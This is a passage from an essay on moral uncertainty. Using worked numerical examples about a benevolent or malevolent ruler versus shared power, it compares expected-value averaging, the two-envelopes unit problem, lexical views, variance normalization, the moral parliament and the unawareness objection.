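Choosing whichever moral view seems more plausible ignores how much is at stake on each. Rozendal gives the example of Jenny, who is 51% confident in one moral theory and 49% confident in another. Each theory's best option scores 100 on that theory and −100 on the other, while a third option scores 99 on both. If Jenny follows the likelier theory, she takes a 49% risk of doing something terrible to gain one point over the third option.

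In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend treating doubt about morality like doubt about facts, wherever the theories can be compared. You multiply the value each theory gives an option by how likely you think that theory is to be correct, then add up the results. For Jenny, the third option scores 99, while the other two score 2 and −2.

For the person torn between weights of 1 and 10, the effective weight is 5.5 if a unit of happiness counts equally on both views, and about 1.8 if a unit of suffering does. At a weight of 1, the ruler is better by 0.145 − 0.039 = 0.106. At a weight of 10, with happiness as the shared unit, shared power is better by 0.39 − 0.145 = 0.245. On average, shared power is better by about 0.07, so she should choose it.

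If suffering is the shared unit, all the second view's numbers are ten times smaller, and it favors shared power by only 0.0245. The average across the views then favors the ruler by about 0.04, so she should choose the ruler.

Neither calculation contains a mistake in arithmetic, but the choice of unit decides how loudly the second view counts in the average.

Both calculations favour the ruler if the person's credence in a weight of 10 is below 30%, and shared power if it is above 81%. Between those figures, the verdict depends on which unit she holds fixed.

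#### Two envelopes

The two-envelope puzzle has the same problem. You hold one of two envelopes and know only that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold twice as much as yours or half as much, so on average it appears to hold 1.25 times as much, and it seems you should swap. But after swapping, you could reason the same way and swap back.

The mistake is to use the amount in your own envelope as the unit. If the envelopes hold £10 and £20, swapping gains you £10 or loses you £10. "Mine" is £10 in "twice mine" and £20 in "half mine", so averaging the two makes no sense.

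Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes a moral version of the two envelopes problem. Two elephants and a human are about to be hurt, and you can protect either the human or both elephants. For the sake of the example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. You think there is a 50% chance that all three matter equally and a 50% chance that they matter in proportion to how many neurons they have.

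If you measure value in humans, the two elephants are worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25, so you should protect the elephants. If you measure it in pairs of elephants, the human is worth either ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should protect the human.

If your doubt were about facts, you could escape the puzzle as you can with money. For example, you might have decided that a certain kind of brain activity is what matters, which scientists have measured in humans but not in elephants. The human then counts as 1 in either case, while the elephants count as ½ or 2. Their average is 1.25, which favors protecting them. When the doubt is about what matters, there is no fixed unit like the pound. Multiplying all of one theory's values by 1,000 leaves its advice unchanged but makes it dominate the average, and Reducing Suffering concludes that no multiplier is the right one.

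This distinction helps some people who are unsure how much weight to put on suffering. Someone may be certain that equal intensities matter equally, yet unsure about the factual question of whether torture is as intense as bliss or ten times as intense. If they have a good idea of how intense bliss is, they can hold happiness fixed and use the average weight of 5.5. If they know agony well but can only guess at bliss, they would hold suffering fixed and get a weight of 1.8.

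#### Choosing a unit by asking what changed

MacAskill and colleagues are less pessimistic about purely moral doubt, though they grant that some theories may have no unit in common. Prioritarians, for example, think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. One could describe this as extra concern for the worse-off or reduced concern for the better-off, and nothing in the theory seems to determine which description is right.

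But they think many comparisons between theories make sense. In their view, two versions of a theory can rank everything identically and still assign different stakes, just as two objects can have the same shape but different sizes. To decide which unit two views share, we then have to decide which version deserves more credence, and one guide is to change our beliefs no more than the argument for the new view requires.

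In one example, Sophie starts out thinking that her family's welfare matters more than strangers', and comes to suspect that everyone's matters equally. If she was moved by how arbitrary it is that these particular people are her family, she should probably think that strangers matter as much as she had always thought her family did. If she was drawn to the new theory's simplicity, she may instead conclude that her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did.

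The same approach would suit someone who started with a weight of 1. If a burn survivor's account convinced her that she had underestimated how bad agony is, her view of happiness hasn't changed, so she should hold happiness fixed and use 5.5. If she instead came to doubt that creating happy people does much good, she should hold suffering fixed and use 1.8. People who can't tell which view changed could split their credence between the two comparisons. In the original example, shared power wins if they think there is more than about a 37% chance that happiness is the right thing to hold fixed.

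This procedure is more principled than picking a unit at random. But it makes the verdict depend on a person's intellectual history, so two people with the same evidence and the same credence in each weight could reach opposite verdicts.

### When a small credence takes over

A lexical view, on which some kinds of suffering can't be offset by any amount of happiness, makes the problem more severe. Suppose someone is 99% sure that suffering and happiness count equally and has 1% credence in a lexical view. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all the suffering in the example is of a kind that happiness can't offset.

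If both views value happiness equally, the lexical view must treat suffering as infinitely bad. One per cent of infinity is still infinite, so the other 99% of her credence has no influence. She should choose whichever arrangement has less expected suffering, even if the difference is tiny and no one can estimate it well. In the original example she would choose shared power, but if shared power brought 0.06 units of suffering instead of 0.02, she would choose the ruler just as firmly.

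MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case. Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but has a little credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he averages across the theories, he should let the ten people die. MacAskill and colleagues don't think he can avoid this conclusion by giving the absolutist theory no credence, because then nothing could ever persuade him of it, not even the agreement of every thoughtful person he knows.

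They also point out that there may be no answer, which is a deeper problem than an unwelcome one. Doug should have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely bad, so the average is undefined. Likewise, someone could hold that no reduction in suffering makes up for losing a benevolent ruler's paradise. A small credence in that view would cancel the lexical view and leave no verdict.

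They mainly reply that infinite stakes cause the same problem in ordinary decisions, since a small chance of an infinitely good heaven would outweigh every worldly consideration. They add that whatever solves that problem will probably solve this one. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose now.

They also suggest that the absolutist theory might agree with its rival about how bad lying is, and regard saving lives as almost worthless by comparison. In the choice between rulers, this means both views agree on how bad suffering is. The lexical view then changes the average only by giving happiness no value in its 1% share, so the effective weight on suffering falls from infinite to 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. Even a 50-50 split between equal weight and the lexical view would give a weight of only 2, and the ruler would win.

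In Doug's case, they find it more intuitive that the theories agree about the value of saving lives, but they aren't certain, and they recommend dividing credence between the comparisons. When suffering is the shared unit, the equal-weight view rates the ruler better by 0.106, and the lexical view rates the ruler worse by 0.039. So her 1% credence in the lexical view no longer decides the verdict if she has at least 0.4% credence in the equal-weight view combined with that comparison. This may not be reassuring, since one small credence has overridden another and the remaining 98% or so had no effect on the result.

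### Equal say and bargaining

Another response is to treat the views like voters instead of looking for a shared unit. The simplest rule scores each view's best option 1 and its worst 0. MacAskill and colleagues reject this rule because it gives too much influence to theories that put every option into one of two categories. In one of their examples, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst case is 10 billion people living in agony. The rule treats the lie as equally bad as those 10 billion lives, so Sophie has to tell the truth.

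They propose instead to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. You divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), weight them by credence, and add them up. They intend this only for theories with no common unit, and argue that it is the best way to give such theories equal influence.

With only two options, equal variance gives each view's preference the same strength, so the more likely view determines the verdict. Adding options that nobody is seriously considering can change this. The table shows the strength of each view's preference in standard deviations, assuming equal credence in weights of 1 and 10.

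| Options on the list | Preference for the ruler at a weight of 1 | Preference for shared power at a weight of 10 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated and distributed control | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie |
| The same, plus an empty future | 0.5 | 2.3 | Distributed control |
| The same three, plus a ruler certain to be malevolent | 0.18 | 0.06 | Concentrated control |

At a weight of 1, an empty future is much worse than either arrangement, so the gap between the two arrangements is small by comparison. At a weight of 10, a ruler certain to be malevolent scores −10, which makes the difference between the original options almost negligible by comparison. Including a horrific future among the options therefore weakens the influence of the view that puts the most weight on avoiding it.

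MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to how one divides the options, and they need a way to measure how much of the range of possibilities each option covers. Rozendal thinks this makes the method very hard to apply to the long-term future. Nobody knows how large or how bad possible futures could be, or how to spread probability over them, and each theory's variance depends on these unknowns.

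Equal variance copes better with the sceptic's view that happiness and suffering share no scale. A person might give that view a credence of 0.01%. One way to represent it is to allow every possible weight on suffering, and to call the ruler better only if he comes out ahead on all of them. But some of those weights are so large that even 0.01% of their value would reverse the average, so that small credence would block any verdict. Once each weight is rescaled to the same variance, none has enough influence to do that.

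Reducing Suffering prefers an alternative, the moral parliament, which doesn't put the views on a shared scale. You imagine your conflicting views as factions that bargain with one another and divide your resources between their favourite projects. Two equal factions would deadlock in a vote between one ruler and shared power, but people are rarely in a position to make that choice and more often decide where to put their effort.

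A donor could pay either to make a benevolent ruler five percentage points more likely, instead of an indifferent one, or to cut the chance of a malevolent ruler from 5% to 2%. The faction that gives suffering a weight of 1 prefers the first option, which raises the expected value of concentrated control by 0.046, compared with 0.032 for the second. The faction that gives it a weight of 10 strongly prefers the second, which raises the expected value by 0.297, compared with 0.055 for the first. Each faction can spend half the money on its own choice without agreeing on whether 0.046 on one scale is more than 0.297 on the other.

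The two factions may even come to agree about the ruler. With a 2% chance that the ruler is malevolent, the break-even weight is about 15, so both would prefer concentrated control to shared power. With a chance above 15%, both would prefer shared power. They are deadlocked only when the chance is between 2.5% and 15%.

### Inputs that nobody knows

All these methods start with specific numbers for the chance of each kind of ruler and for the happiness and suffering that would follow. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni objects to such estimates because people comparing the effects of their choices on the far future haven't thought of many of the possibilities that matter, and have no good reason to assume that the ones they missed will cancel out. He calls this problem "unawareness". For example, someone comparing monarchies with republics in 1700 would not have considered factory-farmed chickens.

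On this view, a figure such as 5% for the chance of a malevolent ruler is an arbitrary pick from a wide range of equally reasonable figures, and more research wouldn't sharpen it. If the ruler has the higher expected value under some of those figures and shared power has it under others, then neither arrangement has the higher expected value overall, and there is no break-even weight on suffering.

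A single expected value can mislead because it reflects the balance of the evidence but not its weight, a distinction Rozendal borrows from the philosopher James Joyce. The balance is how strongly the evidence favors one conclusion, and the weight is how much evidence there is. After three draws from an urn, you might conclude that most of the balls in it are blue. After thirty draws you might conclude the same, but a few more draws would be unlikely to change your mind.

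In one of Rozendal's thought experiments, you have an hour to decide whether to press a button that would permanently end all sentient life. You decline because you believe that pleasure and pain take equal amounts of energy to produce and that future people will more often want pleasure. Thirty years later, scientists prove that suffering takes far less energy to produce. A similar discovery could change the choice between rulers. If a malevolent ruler could produce ten times as much suffering from the same resources, the break-even weight would fall from 3.7 to 0.3, and even people who weigh happiness and suffering equally would have to reject concentrated control.

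Replacing each number with a range shows how far the objection holds. The table varies five inputs one at a time, over ranges that are also invented. Each cell gives the ruler's advantage at the lower and upper ends of the range.

| Input | Range | At a weight of 1 | At a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a malevolent ruler | 2% to 10% | 0.14 to 0.05 | 0.05 to −0.74 |
| Chance of a benevolent ruler | 40% to 60% | 0.01 to 0.20 | −0.36 to −0.14 |
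| Suffering a malevolent ruler causes | 0.5 to 2 | 0.13 to 0.06 | 0.01 to −0.75 |
| Suffering under distributed control | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.14 | −0.35 to 0.06 |
| Happiness under distributed control | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.21 to 0.01 | −0.15 to −0.35 |

If all five assumptions vary together, even over fairly modest ranges, the ruler's advantage lies anywhere between −0.25 and 0.37 at a weight of 1, and between −2.05 and 0.66 at a weight of 10. The advantage can be positive or negative at both weights, so DiGiovanni's objection succeeds against anyone who claims that the calculation identifies the better arrangement.

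Two people who both give suffering a weight of 1 can disagree about whether the chance of a malevolent ruler is 2% or 10% and, if they agree on everything else, both will still choose the ruler over shared power. It is more useful for them to argue about how often rulers are benevolent and how well people would live under shared power, because those inputs change the result about twice as much as the chance of malevolence does.

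At a weight of 10, the same two inputs can't change the verdict on their own, but each of the three inputs about malevolence and suffering can. The chance of a malevolent ruler moves the result nearly four times as much as either the chance of a benevolent ruler or happiness under shared power.

The difference between the two columns doesn't depend on the exact ranges. Raising the weight on suffering multiplies the importance of every estimate of suffering and leaves the importance of the happiness estimates unchanged. A person with a weight of 10 therefore has much more reason to study cruelty in rulers, or whether many powers could enforce a ban on torture, than to refine a forecast of how happy a shared future would be. The ranges are still arguably as arbitrary as the original numbers, and a possibility nobody has thought of might matter more than all five inputs together.
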